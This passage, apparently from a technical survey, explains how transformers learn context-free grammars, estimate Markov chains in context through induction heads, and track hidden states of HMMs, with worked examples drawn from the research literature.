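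A harder test is to make a transformer output the parse. *Approximating CKY with Transformers* (Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman, 2023) trained models to give the most probable tree for sentences from random PCFGs with 20 nonterminals. CKY is a dynamic-programming algorithm that finds this tree. F1 was 98.3 for a grammar with 100 rules, 87.9 with 400 and 74.8 with 800. The test sentences came from the same grammars as the training sentences and had the same 30-word maximum, and the team added training data until performance stopped improving, so neither unfamiliar lengths nor a shortage of data can explain the decline. Using the same weights in every layer and an output method modeled on CKY raised F1 on the 800-rule grammar to 81.8.

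These results are compatible with the cfg3 experiments. A cfg3 string is locally ambiguous, but the whole string nearly always determines its tree. A sentence from the 800-rule grammar often has many plausible trees, and the model must find the most probable one. Khalighinejad and colleagues also required the model to label all the spans independently in one pass, and they note that other designs might do better. Together, the studies support the claim that transformers can learn to recover a tree that the string determines, but not the broader claim that transformers do dynamic programming. The parsing experiments suggest that transformers become less reliable when they must compare the probabilities of rival trees.

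### Why English syntax is an easier case

Allen-Zhu and Li chose layered grammars to give their probes clear targets. In these grammars, every token is at the same depth and no symbol occurs on two levels, so each token has one ancestor to predict at each level. They also trained models on 15 less regular grammars. These models reached good accuracy, but Allen-Zhu and Li could probe only the five grammars they had selected for having mostly unique parses.

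English was much easier. The team extracted a grammar from the Penn Treebank and removed the rare rules, leaving 156. Its strings average 28 tokens, each a part of speech rather than a word. A model with 135,000 parameters produced valid strings about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million parameters reached 99%. Neither size is enough for cfg3f. The English grammar has many more symbols, and neighboring ones often determine their parent. For example, an adverb followed by an adjective must form an adjective phrase in this grammar.

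A model of English could therefore find most phrases through local shortcuts. The cfg3 results show what a network the size of GPT-2 can learn when such shortcuts fail, but it may process ordinary text differently.

### Continuing from a faulty beginning

Real text contains errors, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the models on damaged strings. They gave each of the first 50 tokens a 15% chance of being replaced with a random one, let the model continue, and checked whether the continuation would be valid after the undamaged beginning. Models trained only on correct strings succeeded about 30% of the time.

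Adding errors to the training data greatly increased the success rate. It rose to 79% with random changes to tokens, 82% with random changes to the symbols one level up, and 60% with a fixed pattern of swaps at that level. Adding errors to 10% of the training strings worked about as well as adding them to all of them.

These gains depended on sampling at a low *temperature*, a setting that favors the most probable tokens. When the models sampled from their unaltered probabilities, they completed correct beginnings correctly but continued damaged ones with more errors. Accurate prediction requires this, because early errors in the training data predict later ones. At low temperature, they usually pick the correct token because that token is still more probable than any particular mistake.

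### How the tree emerges during training

The models learned the lower levels of the tree first. After 2,500 training steps, probes on the relative version identified the level above the tokens perfectly, but their accuracy at level 3 was only 69%. By step 100,000, accuracy at level 3 had risen to 93%.

*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) explains how a learner could build the tree from the bottom up. Its grammars have $L$ levels of rules and $v$ symbols per level. Each symbol has $m_2$ rules that produce pairs and $m_3$ rules that produce triples. The rules are chosen at random, but no two symbols can produce the same pair or triple. The learner gets strings labeled with the symbol at the top of the tree and must predict this label for new strings.

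If `ab` and `cd` are both expansions of the same symbol, they have the same pattern of correlations with the top label, because they are connected to it only through their parent. A learner can therefore discover rules by grouping pairs with similar correlations. Some neighboring tokens belong to different phrases or form part of a triple, but their effect on the pair correlations becomes negligible when there are many symbols. To find the triples, the learner subtracts the correlations due to pairs. It then replaces the tokens with their possible parents and repeats the process one level up.

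The amount of data needed depends on when these correlations become stronger than sampling noise. For large $v$, the required number of strings is roughly

$$P^*\approx\left(\frac{2}{p_2^2}\right)^{L-1} v\,m_3\,m_2^{\,L-1}$$

where $p_2$ is the probability of using a pair rule. If pairs and triples are equally likely, each added level multiplies the requirement by $8m_2$. This is exponential in depth, but string length also grows exponentially with depth, so the requirement is only polynomial in length. When a quarter of all possible pairs and triples are valid and $L=3$, it grows as $v^5$, and doubling the number of symbols requires 32 times as much data.

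Convolutional networks followed this $v^5$ prediction closely. Transformers matched the formula in a simpler setting with few rules, where the predicted growth is $v^2$. Parley and colleagues prove that their algorithm works, but they only conjecture that networks use a similar one, since they do not analyze gradient descent.

A language model gets no label for the top of the tree. Parley and colleagues suggest that the token to be predicted could serve as that label, and that correlations over longer distances could reveal higher levels of the tree as the amount of training data grows. Cagnetta and Wyart had found such stages in 2024 in models that predicted only the last token of each string. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) applies the same task to grammars with varying trees and uses the inside and outside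 probabilities to calculate the lowest achievable loss.

In ordinary next-token training, transformers may learn the parts of a grammar together. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) defines a *subgrammar* as the part of a grammar that generates everything below a given nonterminal. It proves that a model's total divergence from the grammar is the sum of its divergences on the top-level subgrammars and on any fixed text between them. This holds because a string's log-probability is a sum over tokens, and each token's term can be assigned to the subgrammar that produced it. In the paper's experiments with small transformers, the losses on all subgrammars fell in parallel.

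The sum does not guarantee parallel learning, because a model could also learn one subgrammar at a time. Schulz and colleagues' proof of parallel learning assumes that a training step that improves the model on one subgrammar does not make it worse on another. Their findings need not conflict with the bottom-up order in cfg3, since all levels can improve at once but at different speeds. Their grammars were also small and unambiguous, so the models did not first have to infer where each phrase ended.

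Recursion magnifies errors. Consider a grammar that rewrites S as `x` with probability $p$, and otherwise as `(S and S)`. Each S produces $2(1-p)$ new S's on average, so a string contains an average of $1/(2p-1)$ S's in total. If the model makes the same error $C$ on each, its total divergence is

$$\frac{C}{2p-1}$$

which is $1.25C$ at $p=0.9$ but $5C$ at $p=0.6$. Deep nesting was also a weakness in itself. On a simple language of nested parentheses, Schulz and colleagues found that errors stayed low when they lengthened the context without adding depth, but grew when they nested it more deeply, even though the correct next-token probabilities were the same in both cases.

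### When models prefer hierarchical rules

Sometimes the training data fits both a rule about the tree and a simpler rule about word order. For example, turning "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question means moving "does" to the front. This word is both the main clause's auxiliary verb (which the hierarchical rule moves) and the first auxiliary in the sentence (which the linear rule moves). The rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

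In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on data that fits both a hierarchical rule and a linear one, then tested them on sentences where only the hierarchical rule gives the right answer. They compared five training objectives on five such tasks. Only language modeling, which predicts every token of both the input and the output, led to high accuracy on all the tasks. Its accuracy still averaged only about 75% on forming English questions and on changing verbs from past to present tense. Some random seeds reached 100% and others did much worse.

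Both rules can exist in one network. Partway through training, a model that followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of test sentences contained one set of attention heads that followed it 100% of the time and another that never did. The team found each set by switching off the other heads. The second set, which followed the linear rule, remained even after the whole model favored the hierarchical rule. When the team supplemented the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a set of heads that followed the linear one.

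Ahuja and colleagues explain the preference by simplicity. A rule that moves the first auxiliary is simple, but a language model has to predict whole sentences, and a grammar with phrases may describe these more compactly than one that generates words from left to right. To test this on verb agreement, they wrote grammars of both kinds and scored each by its size and how well it fit the data. Transformers generalized hierarchically when the phrase-based grammar scored higher, but not on a dataset where the left-to-right grammar did.

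## How transformers estimate a Markov chain from the prompt

An invented grammar stays the same throughout training, so a model can store its rules in the weights. If every training sequence comes from a different source, the model has to work out the rules from the sequence itself. This is *in-context learning*, improving predictions using information in the prompt without changing the weights. Markov chains are a convenient way to test it because the next symbol depends only on visible symbols and a short formula gives the best prediction.

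### The counting estimate

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of 100 symbols. They generated each sequence from a new *transition matrix*, which they did not give to the model. Each entry $P_{ij}$ of the matrix is the probability that symbol $j$ follows symbol $i$. They drew each row uniformly at random from all possible distributions over the $k$ symbols, where $k$ is usually 2 or 3.

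Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times $j$ has followed $i$ in the prompt, and $N_i$ the number of times anything has followed $i$. There are two natural estimates:

$$\text{counting: }\ \frac{c_{ij}}{N_i}\qquad\qquad \text{Bayesian: }\ \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

The counting estimate gives zero probability to any transition that has not yet occurred in the prompt. The Bayesian estimate averages over all possible matrices, weighting each by how probable it makes the prompt. When the rows are drawn uniformly, this is the same as adding one to every count. The result is the best possible prediction, except that it leaves out a little information from the first symbol, which hardly matters in long prompts.

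In the prompt `A B A C A B A`, which uses three symbols, B follows A twice and C follows it once, so counting gives B a 2/3 probability of coming next and C a 1/3 probability. Adding one to each symbol's count gives B (2+1)/(3+3) = 1/2, C 1/3 and A 1/6. These are *bigram* estimates because they use pairs of neighboring symbols. A *unigram* estimate uses only how often each symbol appears, and would give B 2/7.

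### How two attention layers count

A transformer can compute the counting estimate with two attention layers of one head each. The head in the first layer uses the position encoding to attend to the previous position and copies its symbol into the current position's vector. In the second layer, the query is the current symbol and the keys are the copied previous symbols, so the head attends to every position that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current symbol. It averages the symbols at those positions.

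For the example prompt, the last position computes the following:

| Position | Symbol | Copied symbol | Attention from position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 1/3 |
| 3 | A | B | 0 |
| 4 | C | A | 1/3 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 |
| 6 | B | A | 1/3 |
| 7 | A | B | 0 |

The average is 2/3 B and 1/3 C, as required. The second head is an *induction head*, which finds earlier occurrences of the current token and uses what followed them. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021 as retrieving what followed the most recent occurrence. Edelman and colleagues call their version a *statistical* induction head because it averages over all occurrences.

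The first layer is essential because without it, position 2 holds only the symbol B and no information about the A before it. Edelman and colleagues' one-layer models never did noticeably better than the unigram estimate, even with eight times as much training.

### From uniform guesses to bigram counts

The two-layer models reached nearly the best possible loss in stages. Edelman and colleagues compared the models' predictions throughout training with three strategies: uniform guessing, unigram counts and bigram counts. The predictions started out uniform and quickly moved close to the unigram estimate. The loss then barely changed for a long time before dropping suddenly, as the predictions switched to the bigram estimate. By the end, the attention patterns matched the two-layer construction. Ten training runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though the drop came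 at different times.

To test whether the unigram stage helps or hinders learning the bigram solution, the team varied how useful unigram counts were in two-symbol chains. At one extreme, the next symbol hardly depended on the current one, so unigram counts were almost optimal. At the other, the chance of switching was about the same from either symbol, so both symbols were about equally common in the long run and unigram counts were nearly useless. Models trained on the second kind of chain learned the bigram solution much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original mix of chains.

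This suggests that the unigram solution delays learning of the transitions. However, learning the transitions also reduces the loss more on these chains, since the loss stays near 1 bit per symbol without them, which may explain part of the speedup. The team's analysis of a simplified model supports the first explanation. On the original chains, the first training step pushes the first layer toward the current symbol instead of the previous one, which favors the unigram solution. This strong push disappears on chains with equal switching probabilities.

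*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a more general explanation for such plateaus. It proves that solutions using less context than the task requires are near-stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero, so training is slow. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied a modified transformer on a minimal task and found that the delay before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

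### Why gradient descent finds the previous symbol

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that the statistics of the training sequences can be enough for a transformer to learn to look one position back. In the paper's task, most symbols depend on one earlier symbol, the *parent*. Every sequence has the same pattern of parents but a different transition matrix. A Markov chain is the case in which each symbol's parent is the one just before it.

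The simplified transformer has only two trainable matrices. The first sets how much each position attends to each earlier one, and starts at zero, so that attention is uniform. The second sets how strongly the second layer matches the current symbol with the copied ones, and starts with slightly higher values for identical symbols. Training updates the first matrix and then the second.

During the first phase, the gradient increases attention to a symbol's parent fastest. The gradient's size for each earlier position depends on the *mutual information* between the symbol there and the current one, which measures how far the two are from being independent. No other earlier symbol can have more mutual information with the current symbol than the parent does, because it influences the current symbol only through the parent. In a Markov chain, the parent is the previous symbol, so attention converges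 on the previous position.

A two-symbol chain that repeats its last symbol with probability $a$, whichever symbol that is, makes this concrete. With $\lambda=2a-1$, their formula for the push toward the symbol $n$ places back reduces to the average of $\lambda^{n+1}$ over the training chains. Suppose half the chains have $a=0.9$ and half have $a=0.1$:

| Places back | Chains with $a=0.9$ | Chains with $a=0.1$ | Average |
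|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Training most strongly increases the first layer's attention to the previous symbol, but it also increases attention to the symbol three places back. This explains why, in Edelman and colleagues' experiments, the first layer also began to attend more to symbols at other odd-numbered distances shortly before the sudden drop in loss, although only the previous symbol was useful.

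Nichani and colleagues prove that the trained model's loss approaches the minimum as sequences get longer. The model also estimates transition matrices unlike those in training, provided no transition is too rare. The proof assumes unlimited data and a second layer that starts with a preference for matching symbols, since the first layer's gradient is proportional to that preference. Edelman and colleagues started their simplified model without this preference and found that the second layer had to develop it before the first layer could learn to look one place back. The two layers' dependence on each other helps explain why the loss stays flat for so long.

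### Retrieving a known chain or inferring a new one

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues also assumed unlimited data and did not test how well their models handle a change in the distribution of chains. When the set of chains is limited, a model can instead memorize them and work out which one produced the prompt. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied which approach models learn by training two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 chains. Each chain had 10 symbols, and each training sequence was a fresh sample of 512 symbols from one of the chains.

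They described the models' behavior with four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Evidence from the prompt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | How common each symbol is | Average of the training chains, weighted by fit |
| Bigram retrieval | Which symbols follow which | Average of the training chains, weighted by fit |
| Unigram inference | How common each symbol is | The symbol frequencies themselves |
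| Bigram inference | Which symbols follow which | The counting estimate with one added count |

In bigram retrieval, the weight of a chain with transition matrix $T_n$ is proportional to the probability that it would produce the prompt, assuming all chains are equally common in training:

$$P(\text{next}=j\mid\text{current}=i)=\sum_n w_n\,T_n(i,j),\qquad w_n\propto\prod_t T_n(x_{t-1},x_t)$$

Suppose there are only two training chains. In the first, A leads to B with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1. In the second, these probabilities are reversed. In both chains, B and C always lead back to A. The first chain produces the transitions in `A B A C A B A` with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the second with probability 0.009. The weights are therefore 0.9 and 0.1, and B gets a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is better than the 1/2 from bigram inference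 if the prompt came from one of the two chains. But if it came from a new chain, the estimate still stays between 0.1 and 0.9, however long the prompt is.

Two tests distinguished the algorithms. The first shuffled the prompt, which changes bigram predictions but preserves symbol frequencies. The second tested for retrieval by giving the model sequences from a new chain and checking whether the transition matrix implied by its predictions was closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of fresh chains.

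The models relied on retrieval when trained on few chains and on inference when trained on many. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains dropped abruptly as the number of training chains passed about 64, and was almost as low as on familiar chains above that number. With 128 training chains, an induction head formed at around step 600 and the error fell on both familiar and new chains, but it then began to rise again on new chains only.

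Park and colleagues explain this reversal as a competition between bigram inference and bigram retrieval. Inference is quicker to learn in this setting, but retrieval has a lower loss on the training chains because it uses exact knowledge of them. Continued training therefore favors retrieval, even though retrieval does worse on new chains. To track the competition, they fitted each model's predictions with a weighted mix of the four algorithms. They fitted the weights only on the training chains, yet the weights predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall. They could also reconstruct the training chains' transition matrices from neurons in the feedforward layers after a model had returned to retrieval, but not while it was using inference.

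Anything that makes memorization easier also favors retrieval. Making the model's vectors four times longer raised the number of chains needed for bigram inference 16-fold, to 1,024. Two-symbol chains are easy to store because two numbers describe each one, and bigram inference almost never appeared with them, even when there were 2,048. A model that performs well on new chains at one point in training may perform poorly on them later. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the same shift in models trained on a fixed number of tasks, which come to resemble a memorizing predictor more than a generalizing one if they are trained long enough.

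### Chains with longer memory

In an order-$k$ chain, the model has to count what followed earlier occurrences of the whole sequence of the last $k$ symbols. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on order-2 chains, the predictions went through one more stage, moving from uniform to unigram to bigram and finally to trigram estimates, which use groups of three symbols. Models with three heads per layer reached the trigram stage, but models with one head per layer did no better than bigram estimates.

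A straightforward design has $k$ heads in the first layer, each copying one of the last $k$ symbols. Nichani and colleagues found that trained models converge on this arrangement. But *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for a Markov chain of any order. In its constructions, a single head stores several symbols as a weighted average, giving each position three times the weight of the one after it. For $k=2$, the group AB becomes ¾A + ¼B and BA becomes ¼A + ¾B, so the average shows which symbol came first. The second layer then attends to earlier groups with the same code.

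This result is consistent with the failure of Edelman and colleagues' one-head models, which lacked the feedforward networks and layer normalization that the construction needs. The paper's proof that training finds the solution also covers only order 1.

In some Markov chains, the next symbol depends on only a few of the recent symbols. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn which ones. In the paper's analysis, training has three phases. The feedforward network first learns which positions are informative, then each first-layer head concentrates on one of them, and finally the second layer strengthens its matching.

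The informative positions there are the same in every sequence. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) kept one transition matrix for all sequences but varied the *lag*, the distance back to the symbol that determines the next one. For example, suppose the lag is either 1 or 2, and each symbol is usually the same as the one that many places back. The prompt `A B A B A B` would be unlikely at lag 1 but likely at lag 2, so the model should look two places back from the next position and predict A.

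Their three-layer construction does this for any set of consecutive lags. The first layer uses the known transition probabilities to score each possible lag at every position. The second layer collects these scores across the prompt, and the third attends to the symbol at the lag with the highest average. Trained three-layer transformers performed as well as the construction and had similar attention patterns, while two-layer attention-only models could not solve the task. The argument that this method finds the right lag in long prompts depends on an inequality, which the team proved only in simpler cases and otherwise checked numerically.

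### Smoothing the counts

Any particular long sequence of symbols is rare, so the prompt may contain too few exact matches for a good estimate. Older language models that worked by counting had the same problem, which their designers solved by *smoothing*, or moving some probability to unseen continuations. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that induction heads can smooth their counts in two ways.

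One way for a transformer to smooth its counts is to let attention include partial matches. If each matching symbol raises the attention score by $\beta$, then a position where $m$ of the last $k$ symbols match gets a weight of $e^{\beta m}$. A very large $\beta$ gives plain counting, while a smaller one mixes in evidence from partial matches. The other way is to use a special token at the start of the sequence. If the second layer always gives this token some attention, and its vector represents all symbols equally, then it adds the same amount to every symbol's count.

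For `A B A C A B A`, these methods give the following predictions:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Exact matches, plus a start token with the weight of three matches | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| All positions after the first, with matches weighted three times as much | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Using the start token reproduces the Bayesian estimate exactly. The other method resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical technique that mixes estimates from groups of different lengths in fixed proportions, except that in the transformer the proportions change with the prompt. If the exact group has not occurred before, the transformer uses shorter matches instead.

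The team trained transformers on order-2 chains with five symbols. When the continuations of each pair of symbols were drawn independently, models with a start token put a fixed share of their attention on it, and models without one used partial matches. Both kinds of model predicted almost as well as possible. The team then generated chains in which pairs ending in the same symbol tended to have similar continuations. On these chains, the models used partial matches even when they had a start token, and they predicted better than any method that adds a fixed amount to the counts. A hand-built version with only two trainable numbers matched the fully trained transformers.

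Those two numbers set the weights given to a match on the most recent symbol and a match on the one before it. Training made the first weight larger. This is reasonable because the most recent symbol determined which groups had similar continuations, but D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues have not proved that these weights are optimal.

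## How transformers track the hidden state of a process

In a fully visible Markov chain, a model can predict the next symbol by counting what has followed the current one. In a *hidden Markov model* (HMM), the chain runs over states that never appear in the text, and each state emits visible symbols with its own probabilities. Even someone who knows all the probabilities has to infer from the symbols which state the process is in.

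### Updating a belief

For example, a two-state HMM might keep its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. State 1 emits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and state 2 does the reverse. The *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Both probabilities start at one half.

Suppose the first symbol is A. State 1 emits A four times as often as state 2, so the probability that state 1 emitted it is 0.8. The process may then switch, which makes the probability of state 1 at the next step 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The next symbol is therefore A with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 ≈ 0.64. Two more symbols give:

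| Symbols so far | Probability of state 1 at the next step | Probability that the next symbol is A |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| `A` | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| `AA` | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| `AAB` | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The string `BBB` also ends in B, but the probability of A after it is only 0.28. Exact prediction requires the whole history. The older a symbol is, the less it matters, because each possible switch moves the belief 20% closer to one half.

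In general, let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the row vector $\eta$ holds the current belief, the new one after symbol $x$ is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing $x$.

### In-context learning as inference about a document

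If the training text comes from several HMMs, a model also has to infer which one produced a given text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models use this kind of inference to learn from examples in a prompt. For example, a biography on the web tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, and a model must recognize this pattern to predict such documents well. A prompt that lists names with nationalities then provides evidence for the same pattern.

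Their dataset, GINC, is a mixture of five HMMs, each called a *concept*. A hidden state combines an entity, such as a person, with a property, such as nationality. A table of 10 entities and 10 properties gives the token for each pair. The entity rarely changes, while the property changes often. The concepts differ only in their transition probabilities between properties. The training set has 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, and each document follows a single concept.

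A model that fits this distribution exactly would predict

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\theta}p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

where $\theta$ runs over the concepts. Each concept makes its own prediction, weighted by its probability given the prompt. If the examples make one concept overwhelmingly probable, the prediction is simply that concept's.

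The difficulty is that prompts don't look like training documents. A prompt strings together independent examples, so "German" may come just before "Mahatma Gandhi", a transition that is improbable in any biography. These jumps could favor a wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that prediction still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that every wrong concept $\theta$ satisfies

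$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence for the true concept $\theta^*$ from the $k$ tokens of one example, and the right side bounds the misleading evidence from the jump between examples. If the tokens of each example favor the true concept by a factor of 4 and the jump favors a wrong concept by a factor of 2, the true concept gains a net factor of 2 per example, or about 1,000 after ten examples. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding jumps.

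The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that this distribution includes the prompt's concept. It also assumes that the separator between examples does not strongly favor one concept, that examples begin in roughly the states that usually follow a separator, and that every transition between hidden states is possible under the true concept.

Xie and colleagues tested transformers on up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples, as the theory predicts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of 10 tokens each, a 4-layer model reached 60% accuracy and a 16-layer model reached 85%. Larger vocabularies made the task easier because fewer hidden states shared a token.

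Three controls tested the role of the concepts. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from a single concept, and when the training data had random transitions, even though that data contained every possible pair of neighboring tokens. Varied local patterns are therefore not enough, and the documents also need a persistent structure that the model can infer. The models also failed on prompts from five new concepts, much as models trained on only a few chains retrieve the chains they know. The GINC results explain how a model could select a learned pattern, but not how it could learn a new one.

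In *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-transition experiment on their own version of GINC, and in-context learning failed again. In experiments with 10 to 30 concepts, performance improved with more concepts, more documents per concept and longer prompts.

### A fractal in the residual stream

These experiments measured only the models' predictions. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for the beliefs in the activations. They trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3, an HMM with three states and three symbols. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own most likely symbol 77% of the time.

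A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol updates the belief by a rule that maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside itself. With three possible symbols, one step gives three copies, two steps give nine, and so on, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the model's final residual stream to the correct belief for each input, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

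A linear map from 64 dimensions to a plane is flexible enough that it might produce a fractal that is not in the activations. To rule this out, the team kept the same set of beliefs but assigned them to inputs at random. The fitted map then sent every input to the center of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%, so it had not memorized individual points. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

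Mess3 cannot show that the model represents more than its next prediction, because a linear map converts the next-symbol probabilities into the belief, as in the two-state example. Stronger evidence comes from the RRXOR process, which emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and then starts again. The next bit is a fair coin flip both at the start of a cycle and after its first bit, so a model could predict it as well as possible without distinguishing these situations. But they differ in what comes later. After a first bit of 0, for example, the third bit will equal the second.

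The model did distinguish such situations. Distances between its representations of RRXOR beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not those between next-bit probabilities ($R^2=0.31$). No single layer, including the final one, contained this information, but a linear map could recover it from all the layers together.

Training on the next symbol can teach a model to distinguish beliefs that give the same prediction for that symbol, because they may give different predictions for later symbols, which the model will also have to predict. A recurrent network must therefore keep the distinction in its memory. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can look back at the earlier symbols. A linear representation isn't necessary either, since a hand-built transformer solves RRXOR without one. Shai and colleagues did not edit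 the activations, so their results do not show that the model uses the beliefs it represents.

Later experiments extended the result to more complicated data. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on two hidden processes that influence each other, and linear probes recovered its beliefs about each process with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text that looks natural but depends on a hidden variable with eight states. The trained model's belief was again linearly readable, though noisier than the optimal belief.

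### Belief tracking or a short window

A model could also predict well using only the last few symbols. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained on a single three-state HMM. Its attention fell mostly on a few recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. The match was about as close when the predictor used only the last six.

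This is compatible with the belief-state results. Because old symbols lose their influence, a function of recent symbols can approximate the true belief. Shai and colleagues' models had a context of only ten symbols, so a short window differed little from the whole history.

Testing on sequences longer than those used in training can help separate the two explanations. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on HMM sequences and compared the entropy of its predictions with the exact value. The average error was 0.000075 bits up to the training length of 20 steps, 0.0125 at 30 steps and 0.0288 at 50. The paper takes the smooth increase in error as strong evidence that the model updates its belief recursively. But a model that used only a window of recent symbols would also keep working on longer sequences if older symbols mattered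 little. Also, two predictions can have the same entropy while favoring different symbols.

### Learning a new regular language from examples

The transformers trained on GINC's five concepts failed on new ones. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained models on many sets of rules and tested them on sets they had never seen. In its benchmark, RegBench, each set of rules is a randomly generated finite automaton with 4 to 12 states before simplification. An automaton moves between states as it emits symbols, and the strings it can produce form a regular language. Each sequence contains 10 to 20 strings from one automaton.

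Probabilistic automata of this kind are equivalent to HMMs, but here each string has only one possible path through the states. Anyone who knows the automaton can work out its current state from the string, so the difficulty is inferring the rules.

Transformers did this better than recurrent and convolutional models, most of which did worse than simple counting unless they had a lot of training data. But the transformers did not seem to reconstruct the automaton. In an eight-layer model, two heads in early layers attended to the previous symbol, and a later head attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. The later head, an induction head that matches two symbols instead of one, did not attend more to positions where the automaton had been in the same state.

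The predictions fit this picture. The table gives the average distance between a 12-layer transformer's next-symbol probabilities and several alternatives, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap:

| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| Small network given only counts of one, two and three symbols | 0.16 |
| Three-symbol counts | 0.21 |
| Automaton fitted to the prompt by the Baum–Welch algorithm | 0.31 |
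| True automaton | 0.36 |

Some of the transformer's distance from the true automaton is unavoidable, because the comparison used only the first 100 symbols, which may not reveal all the rules. The fitted automaton is a fairer comparison, but the transformer was still closer to the counts than to it. However, probes predicted whether two positions shared a state more accurately from the transformers' activations than from those of other architectures. The transformers may therefore represent some information about the states, even though counting explains most of their predictions.

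### Hidden Markov models in the prompts of pretrained models

Large models trained on ordinary text can also predict HMMs. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested Qwen and Llama models, without further training, on sequences of up to 2,048 symbols from 234 HMMs. In many settings, the models were nearly as accurate as a method that knows the true probabilities. They did worse when the HMM was more random or *mixed* slowly, meaning that its current state affected its states far into the future. The number of hidden states made no difference when the randomness stayed the same.

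High accuracy does not show which method a model uses, especially with fast mixing, where recent symbols carry nearly all the useful information. Dai and colleagues (2026) compared 12 pretrained models with several known algorithms on 75 HMMs, and no single algorithm matched the models on all of them. Three types of algorithm remained plausible. Two predict from a window of recent symbols, and the third, *spectral* methods, estimates a belief-like update rule from the frequencies of short symbol groups. The activations suggested that models use different methods for different HMMs.

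In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence of belief tracking. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. These scores exaggerate the evidence for belief tracking, because in three of the four HMM families, probes could also recover beliefs computed from recent letters fairly well when the prompt came from a process with no memory. A better test is whether the activations reveal more about the belief than the next-letter probabilities do. They did for two HMM families, Wing and Strata, and the difference was largest where theory predicted it would be.

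The team also changed the part of the activations that encoded the belief, at the last ten positions, so that it encoded a different belief. The models' predictions shifted to those implied by the new belief, while inserting random beliefs had no such effect. The next-letter probabilities, which are included in a belief, may account for some of the shift. Even so, the experiment goes beyond Shai and colleagues' by showing that this part of the activations affects the output.

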